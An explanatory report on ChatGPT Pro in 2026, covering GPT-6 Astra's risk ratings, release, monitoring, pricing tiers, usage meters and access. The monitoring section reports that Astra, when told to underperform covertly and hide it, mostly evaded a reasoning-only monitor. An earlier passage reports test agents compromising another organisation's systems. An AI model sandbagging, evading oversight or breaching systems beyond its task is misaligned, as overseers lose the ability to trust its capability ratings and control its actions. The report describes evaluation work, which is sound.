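GPT-6 Pro runs on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI classifies as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. The card's assessment of dangerous capabilities doesn't give separate scores for GPT-6 Pro.

That hardly matters in cybersecurity, because Astra is already rated at the highest level, Critical, and OpenAI's experts tested it with a lot of computing power. They ran it on the "Ultra" reasoning setting with up to 64 subagents and didn't guide its research. In 29 hours, it broke into a build of a widely used browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It then took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so the Critical rating may be somewhat cautious.

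Separate results would be more useful in biology. OpenAI ran four tests for the Critical threshold, and Astra fell short on all of them. The table gives the better score where OpenAI reported scores for two versions of the model.

| What the model had to predict | Astra | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whether altered shells of a virus will package properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations affect the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
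| Which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations will appear as bacterial viruses and plasmids evolve together (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

On the first test, a 14% higher score would reach the threshold. GPT-5.5 Pro's score on GeneBench rose by a larger percentage than that, so GPT-6 Pro could conceivably reach it, although the two scores measure different things. But Astra did no better on this test than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol, so a more capable system may not score much higher. Crossing one preliminary threshold also wouldn't automatically make the model Critical. Running the test on GPT-6 Pro would show whether it scores below the threshold.

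ChatGPT has no GPT-6.2 Pro option, so for OpenAI's newest model the question arises mainly in the API.

### Astra's limited first release

OpenAI first raised the possibility of a Critical rating on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. That summer the company paused some training for two weeks after agents running a cybersecurity test compromised another organisation's systems. OpenAI calls this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident and says Astra wasn't involved.

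The 2025 framework called for halting further development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still promising that update in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. It held back its largest training run until August 28 but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. That was less than a full halt, although OpenAI didn't announce that Astra had reached Critical until September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then, it considered the safeguards good enough for release.

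On September 3, OpenAI published the system card and released Astra to a limited set of organisations. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users were to get access within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). That schedule left little time before the wider release to find problems the tests had missed.

Paying for Pro doesn't unlock Astra's full cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI reserves some of them for approved defenders, who have to apply or verify their identity. In a test of writing exploits to prove that a flaw is real, Astra completed 92% of requests with this access, called Daybreak Blue, and 2.4% without it.

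### The monitor that can pause a conversation

OpenAI also released Astra with a monitor for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions the user didn't intend or authorise. The monitor covers all of Astra's tool use outside the company and requires significant computing power, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI says its internal monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

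The monitor checks the model's hidden reasoning, its actions and the conversation for signs of trouble, such as an agent transferring sensitive data without permission or making destructive changes nobody asked for. It runs alongside the agent, so it doesn't have to approve each step first. If it detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In ChatGPT and Codex, users may be able to review what happened and continue, while a task running through the API stops.

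Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that false alarms can interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If a Pro subscriber leaves an agent running overnight, it could stop after an hour.

Astra is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read only their reasoning caught Sol nearly every time, but Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model covertly underperformed on purpose. A model that hid its abilities this way could get too low a rating in capability tests. So far, the evidence comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring.

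Longer reasoning may make evasion harder. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had less control over longer stretches of its written reasoning, and in one of OpenAI's tests Astra gave itself away more often at higher effort. But in another test, some successful attacks at the highest effort settings included no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack in that test.

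OpenAI has since begun to let outsiders check its work more closely. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

### Subscribers as early users

Pro subscribers often get new agents before most other people, as they did with deep research. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI began offering dots, always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra, to adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans. The launch excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI added a section on dots to the Astra system card the same day, so outside researchers had no time to study the section before subscribers could start using dots.

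When OpenAI releases an agent to a small group of subscribers first, fewer people are exposed if something goes wrong, and the company can restrict or ban the accounts of those who misuse it. Subscribers also use files, instructions and connected apps that testers may not have thought of. But someone who pays $100 or $200 isn't necessarily trustworthy and may not know how to supervise an agent.

The risk to subscribers has also grown. The main danger with deep research was that a report might contain mistakes, which a careful reader could catch. A dot has its own cloud computer, can use the apps its owner connects, and keeps working between conversations. The owner decides what it may do alone, with the monitor as a backup, but OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss misaligned behaviour or act only after the harm is done.

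## 2026: three prices and a usage meter

During 2026, OpenAI turned ChatGPT Pro from one plan into three, which differ mainly in how much a subscriber can use. OpenAI stopped selling the $200 plan for almost three weeks, brought it back with about half the usage, and reversed that cut a month later after complaints.

### The $100 plan

OpenAI launched the $100 plan on April 9, according to PAS7 Studio, a software company that cites OpenAI's release notes. Anthropic had been selling a $100 plan for a year, and Particle News' *OpenAI launches $100 ChatGPT Pro tier focused on Codex usage* called the new plan a direct challenge to Claude Code. By then, OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, had more than 3 million weekly users, after growing fivefold in three months.

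Both Pro plans offered the same advanced models and tools, so the extra $100 bought only more usage, which OpenAI stated as a multiple of the Plus allowance. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed 5 times the Plus usage of Codex for the $100 plan, raised to 10 times until May 31, and 20 times for the $200 plan.

After May, the $100 plan cost five times as much as Plus and provided five times the usage, but the next $100 bought three times as much usage as the first. A programmer who often ran out on the $100 plan therefore had a strong reason to upgrade to the $200 plan.

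An allowance set as a multiple of Plus depends on the Plus limits, which OpenAI also changed in April. It spread Codex use more evenly over the week, which made long sessions on a single day harder. On July 13, Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits* (2026) reported that OpenAI was removing the five-hour limit, which caps how much of the weekly allowance a subscriber can use in one stretch. The limit returned for Plus on August 25. Thibault Sottiaux, the OpenAI executive in charge of Codex and ChatGPT, said this would help the company manage its computing. According to Android Authority, he also said that Plus users, many of them casual or new, often used up their weekly limit by accident and were then confused.

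Pro subscribers still have no five-hour limit, so they can use a whole week's allowance on one long job. They may then have to wait until the next week or pay for more.

### The sales pause and the cut

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first users on September 3, but the wider launch was late. To make up for the delay, it gave eligible Plus, Pro and Business subscribers one free reset on September 3 and another on September 4, each restoring a used allowance to full. On September 7, OpenAI automatically reset the allowances of everyone eligible.

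On September 10, OpenAI stopped selling new $200 subscriptions, though newcomers could still buy the $100 plan. *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* (Keverenge, 2026) attributed this to unprecedented demand for Astra.

Turning away customers willing to pay $200 makes sense if computing is scarce, because the $100 plan can bring in more money for the same amount of computing. Under the spring usage multiples, one subscriber using the full $200 allowance needed as much computing as four using the full $100 allowance, who together paid $400.

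Sales resumed on September 29, a day earlier than Sottiaux had said. The price was still $200, but Sottiaux said the new allowance covered roughly half as much usage as the old one, measured at API prices. OpenAI also emailed existing subscribers that their allowance would shrink, and Constantin reported that the cut was due on October 30. For the month until then, new subscribers would get less Work and Codex usage than existing ones for the same $200.

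Pro 500 went on sale the same day, with the faster Ultrafast service and more usage than either of the other plans. Before the launch, TestingCatalog had found it in ChatGPT's subscription screens under the name Pro Max. One version of the screen showed a price of $600 including VAT.

OpenAI justified the smaller allowance by saying its models had become more efficient. It had just released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at lower API prices, so each dollar of usage bought more. Sottiaux also promised not to bring back the five-hour limit on the $200 plan and said more features outside the allowance were coming.

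The strength of this argument depends on the model. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates how many messages a Plus subscriber can send in five hours, and the range for GPT-6 Sol is about three times as high as the range for Astra. At that ratio, a subscriber whose allowance was halved could send about 1.5 times as many messages after switching from Astra to Sol, but only half as many if they stayed with Astra. OpenAI had paused sales because of demand for Astra, so its argument was weakest for the customers most likely to be affected.

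Subscribers objected that they would pay the same price for half the usage. On October 29, the day before the cut was due, OpenAI cancelled it. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*, quotes Sottiaux's post: "We heard your kind feedback and won't be reducing usage limits for Pro 200".

Sottiaux also wrote that OpenAI was doubling the limits on all three Pro plans. The limits did double on Pro 100 and Pro 500, but on Pro 200 they doubled only for subscribers with the smaller allowance, which brought them level with everyone else on the plan. Subscribers who had paid $200 a month since the spring got no increase. The doubling covered Work and Codex but not the weekly quota of GPT-6 Pro messages in chat, which stayed the same on Pro 100 and Pro 500.

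The table gives each plan's Work and Codex allowance as a multiple of Plus. OpenAI published the spring figures, which are for Codex. The later figures are calculated on the assumption that nothing else changed.

| Plan | Price compared with Plus | Spring 2026 | New subscribers, September 29 | From October 29 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pro 100 | 5 times | 5 times (10 until May 31) | 5 times | 10 times |
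| Pro 200 | 10 times | 20 times | about 10 times | 20 times |
| Pro 500 | 25 times | – | not published | double its September level |

If those figures are right, Pro 100 and Pro 200 now both give twice as much usage per dollar as Plus. Pro 500 would need 50 times the Plus allowance to match them. OpenAI says only that Pro 500 includes the most usage of the three, so buyers can't tell from the published multiples whether it gives more or less usage per dollar than the other two.

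The reversal also undid the improvement in OpenAI's finances expected from the September cut. On SemiAnalysis's June figures, the break-even point for Pro 200 would have stayed at 5.7% of maximum usage, and doubling the Pro 100 allowance would have lowered that plan's break-even point to the same level. Models that are cheaper to run will have raised both since June, by an unknown amount.

### What the meter counts

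When OpenAI launched Work in July, the new agent shared a usage allowance with Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work* reported that a task's usage would depend on its size and complexity and on the chosen model. Subscribers can see their remaining allowance and when it resets under Settings → Usage.

According to OpenAI, a task's usage depends on the model, the amount of context it processes, reasoning, tool use, searches for information, caching and the speed setting. Context is the text the model takes in, such as the conversation so far or the files in a programming project.

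These can add up to large differences, as OpenAI's estimates for Plus show. They are for messages that Codex or Work handles on the user's own computer:

| Model | Messages in five hours on Plus |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5–45 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15–160 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 15–150 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 350–3,000 |

With Astra, a light user gets nine times as many messages as a heavy one. The choice of model matters even more, since Luna's message ranges are about 70 times Astra's. That is less than the hundredfold gap in their token prices, perhaps because Astra uses fewer tokens for the same task.

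OpenAI advises people who normally run Sol at high effort to try Astra at low or medium effort, because Astra at low effort can do better than Sol at high. Astra can therefore be economical on hard tasks despite its price.

If an agent makes a mistake or doesn't finish, the attempt still uses up part of the allowance. A subscriber who needs two attempts to get a working program uses allowance on both, much as an API customer pays for both. The number of tasks a subscriber can finish therefore depends on the model's reliability as well as the size of the allowance.

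OpenAI gives conflicting accounts of whether its support staff can investigate when the meter seems wrong. It says in its help page on the Pro plans that they can check whether it counted usage incorrectly. But it says in its guide to Astra that support staff can't investigate why someone on a personal plan reached a limit sooner than expected.

### Paying for speed

Subscribers can also spend their allowance on faster answers. Compared with the Standard setting, Fast mode uses the allowance at 2.5 times the rate, and Ultrafast at 8 times. An allowance that covers 100 identical tasks at Standard therefore covers:

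Fast: 100 ÷ 2.5 = 40 tasks

Ultrafast: 100 ÷ 8 = 12.5 tasks

Someone who has done 60 Standard tasks has enough allowance left for 16 in Fast mode or five in Ultrafast. The rates measure how quickly the allowance runs down, and OpenAI doesn't promise that Ultrafast will be eight times as fast as Standard.

Among the personal plans, only Pro 500 includes Ultrafast. Even if that plan included 50 times the Plus allowance, a subscriber who ran everything in Ultrafast could do only about 6.25 times as much work as a Plus subscriber at Standard speed. By the estimates above, Pro 100 at Standard speed would allow more, for a fifth of the price. Ultrafast makes most sense for the few tasks where a person is waiting for each result, such as fixing a website that is down.

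The 8-times rate applies to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI has separate guidance on Ultrafast for the newer GPT-6.2 models, so the example may not apply to them.

When the allowance runs out, a subscriber can continue with credits, which OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* describes as a pay-as-you-go addition for features such as Codex, Work and ChatGPT for Excel. OpenAI charges credits according to the model and the number of tokens, much as it prices the API. In a 2026 offer to business customers, it valued 2,500 credits at $100, or four cents each. At that rate, a task that uses 10 credits at Standard speed costs 40 cents.

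With credits, Ultrafast costs 6 times the Standard rate instead of 8. The 10-credit task would cost 60 credits, or $2.40 at the business price. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference on its help page. Subscribers get their included usage at a steep discount, so the higher rate there may be meant to discourage them from spending it on the most expensive service. Buying credits on Pro 100 or Pro 200 doesn't unlock Ultrafast.

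Eligible Plus and Pro subscribers can also buy a reset, which refills the weekly allowance as soon as they pay. They can't save it for later, so anyone who buys one early loses whatever usage they had left. The next free weekly reset comes seven days after their first request following the purchase.

This is close to the usage-based pricing that Sam Altman considered in early 2025, but OpenAI kept the flat monthly fee and added charges for extra usage. A subscriber who never buys credits or resets can't get an unexpected bill.

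### The undercount in November

In November 2026, OpenAI found that it had been undercounting some use of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It told subscribers in an email titled "An update to Codex usage". Gupta (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that the email gave no figures.

Sottiaux said separately that subscribers would reach their limits 40% faster with Astra and 25% faster with Sol than in the previous week. Barlow (2026) reported the correction in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* on November 26, less than two weeks after the models came out.

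If "40% faster" means that each task now uses 1.4 times as much of the allowance, the change works out as follows for a subscriber whose allowance covered 100 tasks before the correction:

Astra: 100 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 71 tasks

Sol: 100 ÷ 1.25 = 80 tasks

OpenAI had accidentally given most users a discount of about 29% on Astra and 20% on Sol, and said it wouldn't charge anyone for the difference. The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026) reported that Go, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers would each get one free usage reset as an apology.

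Sottiaux said that even after the correction, an allowance lasted longer with GPT-6.2 than with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI承认GPT-6.2计费出错* (2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in The Decoder. Subscribers were therefore better off than at the start of November, but worse off than in the middle of the month.

The mistake had favoured subscribers, but it drew attention to how little they could check. Gupta called the meter a black box, and the German journalist Stegmüller wrote in *KI-Abos* that OpenAI remained opaque. McNeal had made the same point in October, when OpenAI doubled its limits without publishing a figure for any plan's allowance. A subscriber can see that 30% of the allowance is left, but not how large the allowance is. If OpenAI reduced it by a tenth, the display would still start at 100%.

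Subscribers had complained about this on OpenAI's own forum. In the *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread*, one wrote that the first message of a new Codex chat could use about 10% of a short-term limit. This can happen without any error, since an agent may have to read much of a project before it changes a line of code. The user could not tell beforehand how much of the limit a message would use, and asked for "predictable, usable limits" instead of unlimited use.

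OpenAI has a reasonable case for not promising a number of tasks, since a task can be anything from a one-line fix to a rewrite of a large program. But it could publish the weekly allowance in credits, because it already sells credits and lists how many each model's tokens use. Subscribers could then compare Pro 500 with two and a half Pro 200s, or notice when an allowance had changed. Leaving the figure out gives OpenAI more freedom to adjust the plans when computing capacity is short.

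### One allowance for Chat and Work

As of early December, OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one experience and putting both, along with Codex, under a single metered allowance. Until now, chat has had its own limits, so a subscriber who had used up the allowance for Work and Codex could still discuss the same problem with a reasoning model in the Chat tab.

OpenAI emailed subscribers in early November about its plan to combine ChatGPT's chat and work modes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI合并ChatGPT聊天与工作模式* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic had similarly combined its chat service and its office agent, Cowork, in September. OpenAI began the trial on November 24, when Sottiaux announced that a small group of Pro subscribers had the combined version. The company wanted their feedback before going further.

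*ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026) described the new rules from OpenAI's support page. The shared allowance will cover Plus, Pro and Business plans. OpenAI will measure chat in tokens instead of messages, so a question about a long document will use more than a short question. Chats with the Instant setting, which answers without long reasoning, won't count toward the allowance. Subscribers who run out can wait, upgrade, or buy credits for the features that accept them.

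Counting tokens instead of messages could make a big difference to some subscribers. At GPT-6's Enterprise rates, a 1,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer costs 1.2 cents. Attaching a 200,000-token report raises that to 41 cents, about 34 times as much. Under a message limit, the question counts as one message with or without the report. OpenAI may not use exactly these rates for subscribers, but a lawyer who uploads case files all day is likely to notice the change more than someone who asks short questions.

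OpenAI told TechCrunch that most users were unlikely to hit limits more often, though a few heavy users might hit them sooner. An invented example shows how both could be true. Suppose a plan now includes 40 units of chat and 60 units of Work and Codex each week. The table shows how many units three subscribers could use under this system and under two possible shared allowances.

| Subscriber's weekly needs | Separate limits | Shared allowance of 100 | Shared allowance of 80 |
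|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Light user: 15 chat, 20 agents | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Programmer: 10 chat, 75 agents | 70 | 85 | 80 |
| Heavy user of both: 40 chat, 60 agents | 100 | 100 | 80 |

The programmer gains even if the shared allowance is smaller than the two old ones combined, because unused chat allowance can go to Codex. The heavy user of both loses a fifth. If OpenAI added the old allowances together and measured chat as before, nobody would run out sooner. Its warning about heavy users therefore suggests that the total is smaller for some people, or that counting tokens will make their chats use more of it. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the new allowance, so outsiders can't tell which.

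That omission is behind much of the criticism. TechRadar's November 3 opinion piece, *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*, predicted that many paying customers would be unhappy with the trade-off. Some subscribers feared they would get less access to the reasoning models for the same fee. According to Free Press Journal, the news site Decrypt asked OpenAI whether subscribers would keep their combined usage but received no answer before publishing.

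The change may also affect Pro subscribers' weekly quota of GPT-6 Pro messages. On its pricing page, OpenAI says that from December, usage will have "a shared limit across all of ChatGPT and Codex". Taken literally, that includes GPT-6 Pro, which uses several times as many tokens as the ordinary model. Subscribers who ask GPT-6 Pro difficult questions might then have less usage left for Codex.

The exemption for Instant is also limited, at least on the Business plan, where OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may start reasoning automatically while Instant is selected and that this can count against the user's reasoning allowance. If the same rule applies to Pro under the shared allowance, a subscriber who uses only Instant could still use some of it.

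The wider rollout had no confirmed start by December 5. *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter* (Faisal, 2026) described the trial on November 30 as still limited to a small group of Pro subscribers, and on December 5 OpenAI's guide to Astra still treated chat limits as separate from those for Work and Codex. Plus subscribers were already complaining about new limits around the start of the month. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* quoted one who had used a quarter of an allowance in that time. The complaints could be an early sign of the merger, but OpenAI had also just corrected the GPT-6.2 undercount, which would have had a similar effect.

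### Compared with "unlimited" in 2024

Two years after launching Pro, OpenAI still calls some parts of ChatGPT "unlimited", but they are the parts that cost it the least to run.

| Unlimited for $200 in December 2024 | Nearest equivalent in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat with GPT-4o | Instant chat, unlimited on Pro |
| Advanced Voice | ChatGPT Voice, unlimited on Pro 200 as of September |
| Reasoning with o1 and o1-mini | Reasoning chats, which will draw on the shared allowance |

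In August 2026, OpenAI removed the limit on text chats for free users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*. Free users get a weaker model, but they no longer have to pay for unlimited text chat.

Voice limits still differ between plans. In September, OpenAI capped voice use at 3 hours a day on Plus and 15 hours on the $100 plan, with no cap on the $200 plan, according to *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések* (2026), the Hungarian edition of its release notes. Most people are awake for about 15 hours a day, so unlimited voice adds little for a single user.

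The loss of unlimited reasoning matters more. In 2024, Pro subscribers could ask o1 as many hard questions as they wanted, and some people paid $200 mainly for that. Under the shared allowance, each such question will leave a little less usage for Codex.

Even so, the metered plan can provide far more computing than most people could have used by typing. Fifty questions a day, each with a 20,000-token answer, would cost about $1,200 a month at the API price of GPT-6.2 Astra. SemiAnalysis used programming agents to get $14,000 worth out of the $200 plan, more than ten times as much. OpenAI could hardly offer such agents without a limit.

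The usage meter also lets OpenAI relax some of its old rules. Since September 2026, a limited trial has let some Plus and Pro subscribers use their ChatGPT allowance in other companies' apps. Subscribers choose which apps can draw on the allowance and how much each can use, and connecting more apps doesn't increase the total. OpenAI still bans extracting data automatically and reselling access.

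## Who gained access to OpenAI's best models

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pro under the line "Broadening usage of frontier AI" and promised in the same announcement to bring many of Pro's new capabilities to its other subscribers. Since then, subscribers have got much more use for their money and hundreds of millions more people have gained access to a good model, but access to the best model has spread less. In ordinary chat, free and paying users now get different models, unlike in the summer of 2025.

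### More use and more users

Accounts differ on whether Plus subscribers could send a reasoning model 50 messages a week or 50 a day at the end of 2024. In August 2025, OpenAI gave them 3,000 a week with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Plus still cost $20, so subscribers got between nine and sixty times as many messages for the same money.

That same month, OpenAI also raised free users' daily limit on voice conversations from minutes to hours, and a year later it removed the limit on their text chats. It kept limits on file uploads, images and other tools. Thurrott's *ChatGPT Free Users Can Now Enjoy Unlimited Text Chats* pointed out that this weakened the case for the $8 Go plan, since people had mainly bought Go to send more messages. Go still offers more voice chats, uploads and images, and a longer memory.

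OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 at ₹399 a month, about $5. By the end of October it was on sale in 98 countries, and by January 2026 it was on sale everywhere ChatGPT is available. OpenAI said Go helped double its number of paying users in India, according to Asianet Newsable.

ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in September 2025 and, according to OpenAI, 1.2 billion a year later. About 100 million of them, or roughly one in twelve, pay for a subscription. Pro subscribers make up at most about one in a thousand users if their number stayed within OpenAI's early-2026 forecast, though the $100 plan may have pushed their number above that.

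### Who gets the best model

The table shows what different users could select in ordinary chat at four points in time. The last column covers personal plans only, because some business customers also get Pro models.

| Date | Free | Plus | Pro only |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | GPT-4o | o1 | o1 pro mode |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | GPT-5, with a choice of GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 Pro |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
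| Since October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Pro, which uses GPT-6 Astra |

Free and paying users had the most similar access to models in August 2025, when GPT-5 became the default for everyone who logged in. Free users had lower limits, but ChatGPT could automatically use reasoning for their harder questions. OpenAI ended this automatic switching for Free and Go users in December 2025, and they then had to select Thinking themselves.

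Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Just Got a Massive Upgrade* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was initially releasing GPT-5.5 only to paying customers, and GPT-5.5 Pro only to Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers. Free users got the quick version, GPT-5.5 Instant, on May 5.

OpenAI made a larger change in August 2026, when it moved Free and Go users to GPT-5.6 Luna and gave Plus and Pro subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. It announced unlimited free text chats at the same time, and the two decisions were probably connected. In the GPT-6 generation, Luna's tokens are far cheaper than Sol's, so OpenAI can afford to answer far more questions with Luna.

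Free users weren't necessarily worse off, since a newer small model can outperform an older large one. They also got a "Think" button for harder questions. But their main gain was more messages rather than a better model.

Plus subscribers have more access to OpenAI's best models than the table suggests, because they can use Astra in Work and Codex. Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that Astra began reaching Pro and Business customers on September 4, a day after the first limited release, and Plus subscribers after that. Work and Codex also have OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 models. Plus and Pro subscribers therefore differ mainly in how much they can use Astra.

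Some settings have remained unavailable on Plus. In September 2025, OpenAI let Plus subscribers choose between two lengths of reasoning and gave Pro subscribers two more, including the longest, called Heavy. When it renamed the settings in June 2026, Heavy became Extra High and was still only for Pro plans, as were Pro Standard and Pro Extended. As of December 2026, Pro is still the only personal plan with GPT-6 Pro.

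### How long other users waited for new features

OpenAI has also released many features to Pro subscribers first. The table shows how long other users waited for each feature after its first Pro release. A dash means OpenAI's release notes don't give a clear date.

| Feature | First on Pro | Wait for Plus | Wait for Free and Go |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Deep research | February 2, 2025 | under 4 weeks | about a year at most |
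| Record mode, which transcribes and summarises meetings | June 18, 2025 | 28 days | – |
| Searching Dropbox and Box files from a chat | June 24, 2025 | 48 days | – |
| Using Gmail and Google Calendar in a chat | August 12, 2025 | 1 day | – |
| Pulse, a daily personal briefing | September 25, 2025 | never arrived | never arrived |
| Personal finance tools (US only) | May 15, 2026 | 42 days | 140 days |
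| Dots | September 29, 2026 | 64 days | still waiting |

Features that reached Plus took about two months at most to get there. This is based on announcement dates, and OpenAI often releases features gradually, so some people waited longer.

Early access has also become cheaper. In February 2025, anyone who wanted to try deep research before it reached Plus had to pay $200 for a month. Since April 2026, early access has required only the $100 plan. Someone who subscribed to it on September 29 only to get a dot would have made three monthly payments before dots reached Plus, and paid $240 more than a Plus subscriber over those three months.

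Limited computing power explains some of the delays. In August 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-4.5, an older model, was available only to Pro users "due to GPUs", the chips that run its models. Limited computing power can't explain much of the delay with the finance tools, which connect to a user's bank accounts and show spending, bills and investments. Starting with a small group probably made more sense for those tools because mistakes with people's money could be serious.

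OpenAI doesn't always release new features to Pro users first. In July 2026, it offered its health tools to Free, Go, Plus and Pro users in the US at the same time. These tools let users connect medical records and ask questions about test results.

Only Pro subscribers ever had Pulse. It researched topics overnight, based on a subscriber's past chats and interests, and presented the results the next morning. Almost nine months after its launch, OpenAI announced that it would retire Pulse and replace it with scheduled tasks, which Plus subscribers already had. In August 2026, eleven months after Pulse launched, free users got up to three scheduled tasks, each running at most once a day, which is enough for a daily briefing similar to Pulse.

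### Dots on Plus

Dots run on Astra and keep working between conversations, which makes them expensive to offer widely, so they are the best recent test of OpenAI's promise to its other subscribers. OpenAI introduced them in September (*Introducing dots*), tested them with some Plus subscribers in November, and announced the wider release on December 2.

A dot can watch apartment listings for places within a budget. It can also notice that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the owner approves, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. In the US, a dot can also buy things for Plus and Pro subscribers, who must approve each purchase.

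Keverenge (2026) noted in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that a dot on a personal account had required a Pro plan, at $100 or more. It now requires only the $20 Plus plan. Free and Go users still had no dots on December 3, according to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026). In countries where Meta's agent Muse is available, they can use it for free to watch listings and flag missed emails.

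Subscribers on other plans who have a dot may not be able to use it as much as Pro subscribers can. For the first month after the September launch, OpenAI didn't count dots' work towards Pro subscribers' allowances, and it said it would set terms for each plan later. If that work now counts towards allowances, a Plus subscriber will have to give a dot fewer jobs than a Pro subscriber can.

### Subscribers outside the US

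Subscribers who paid more didn't always get features sooner. At launch, OpenAI withheld dots from Pro subscribers, including those on Pro 500, in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Those subscribers got dots on December 2, the same day as Plus subscribers.

OpenAI has withheld some features from Pro subscribers in parts of Europe since the plan's first week. On December 12, 2024, it began adding live video and screen sharing to voice chats, but not for Plus and Pro subscribers in the European Union and four nearby countries. In 2025, it withheld many connections to other services, such as Dropbox and Google Drive, from personal subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

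Computer History, which lets ChatGPT refer to a user's recent activity in Mac apps and websites, reached Pro subscribers there only a week after everyone else. Many of the delayed features read personal files or activity, so privacy law is a likely reason for the delays, but the release notes contain no explanation.

OpenAI has limited the finance tools to the US on every plan. When free users in the US got them in October 2026, Pro subscribers in other countries still couldn't use them.

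### Free programmes and advertising

When OpenAI launched Pro in 2024, it also gave ten free subscriptions to medical researchers at leading US institutions, including Catherine Brownstein, who looks for genes behind rare diseases, and Rhoda Au, who studies ageing and dementia. At list price, the ten subscriptions were worth $2,000 a month, a tiny fraction of Pro's revenue soon afterwards.

The 2026 programmes are much larger, and OpenAI lists several:

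| Programme | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians (April) | Verified clinicians in the US | A free version with medical search, citations and help with documentation |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers (July) | Faculty and postdoctoral researchers | A free workspace for up to five people for 12 months, with Pro-level limits |
| Codex for Students (March) | Verified university students in the US and Canada | $100 of credits for Codex, valid for 12 months |
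| Rosalind Academic Plan (October) | Life sciences labs at US universities | Up to 30 free Business seats for up to 12 months |

The researchers' programme comes closest to offering Pro for free. Five Pro 200 subscriptions would cost $12,000 a year, which many research groups couldn't justify. Applicants need an institutional email address, a qualifying paper and a short description of their planned research. These requirements exclude independent researchers and most people who need a strong model for other work.

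Three of the four programmes are open only to people in the US, or in the US and Canada. From November 2025 to January 2026, OpenAI instead offered people in India a free year of Go. Go users now get the same chat model as Free users, so the people least able to afford Pro have mostly received more use of a weaker model.

Three of the programmes also have a time limit. They may bring OpenAI new customers, since a lab that has organised its work in ChatGPT for a year has good reason to pay for another year.

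Many free users see ads. OpenAI began testing ads on Free and Go in the US in February 2026, then extended them to Australia, New Zealand and Canada in April and to the UK in June. Plus and Pro have no ads. OpenAI says ads help it keep ChatGPT available "at free and affordable price points".

OpenAI chooses ads based partly on what a person is discussing and, if personalisation is on, on past chats and memories. It says advertisers never see the chats and ads don't affect the answers. During the US test, it kept ads out of conversations about health and politics and didn't show them to anyone it believed was under 18. Go subscribers see ads even though they pay $8 a month.

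### Whether a high price widens inequality

If Pro helps people earn more, it may widen inequality, because the people who benefit can already afford it. Someone who earns $100 an hour recovers the $200 price by saving two hours a month, but someone who earns $5 an hour has to save forty.

Differences between countries are even larger. In 2024, economic output per person was roughly $86,000 in the US, $4,900 in Indonesia and $2,700 in India. The table shows the US price of a year's subscription as a share of those figures.

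| Country | Plus, $240 | Pro 100, $1,200 | Pro 200, $2,400 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| US | 0.3% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
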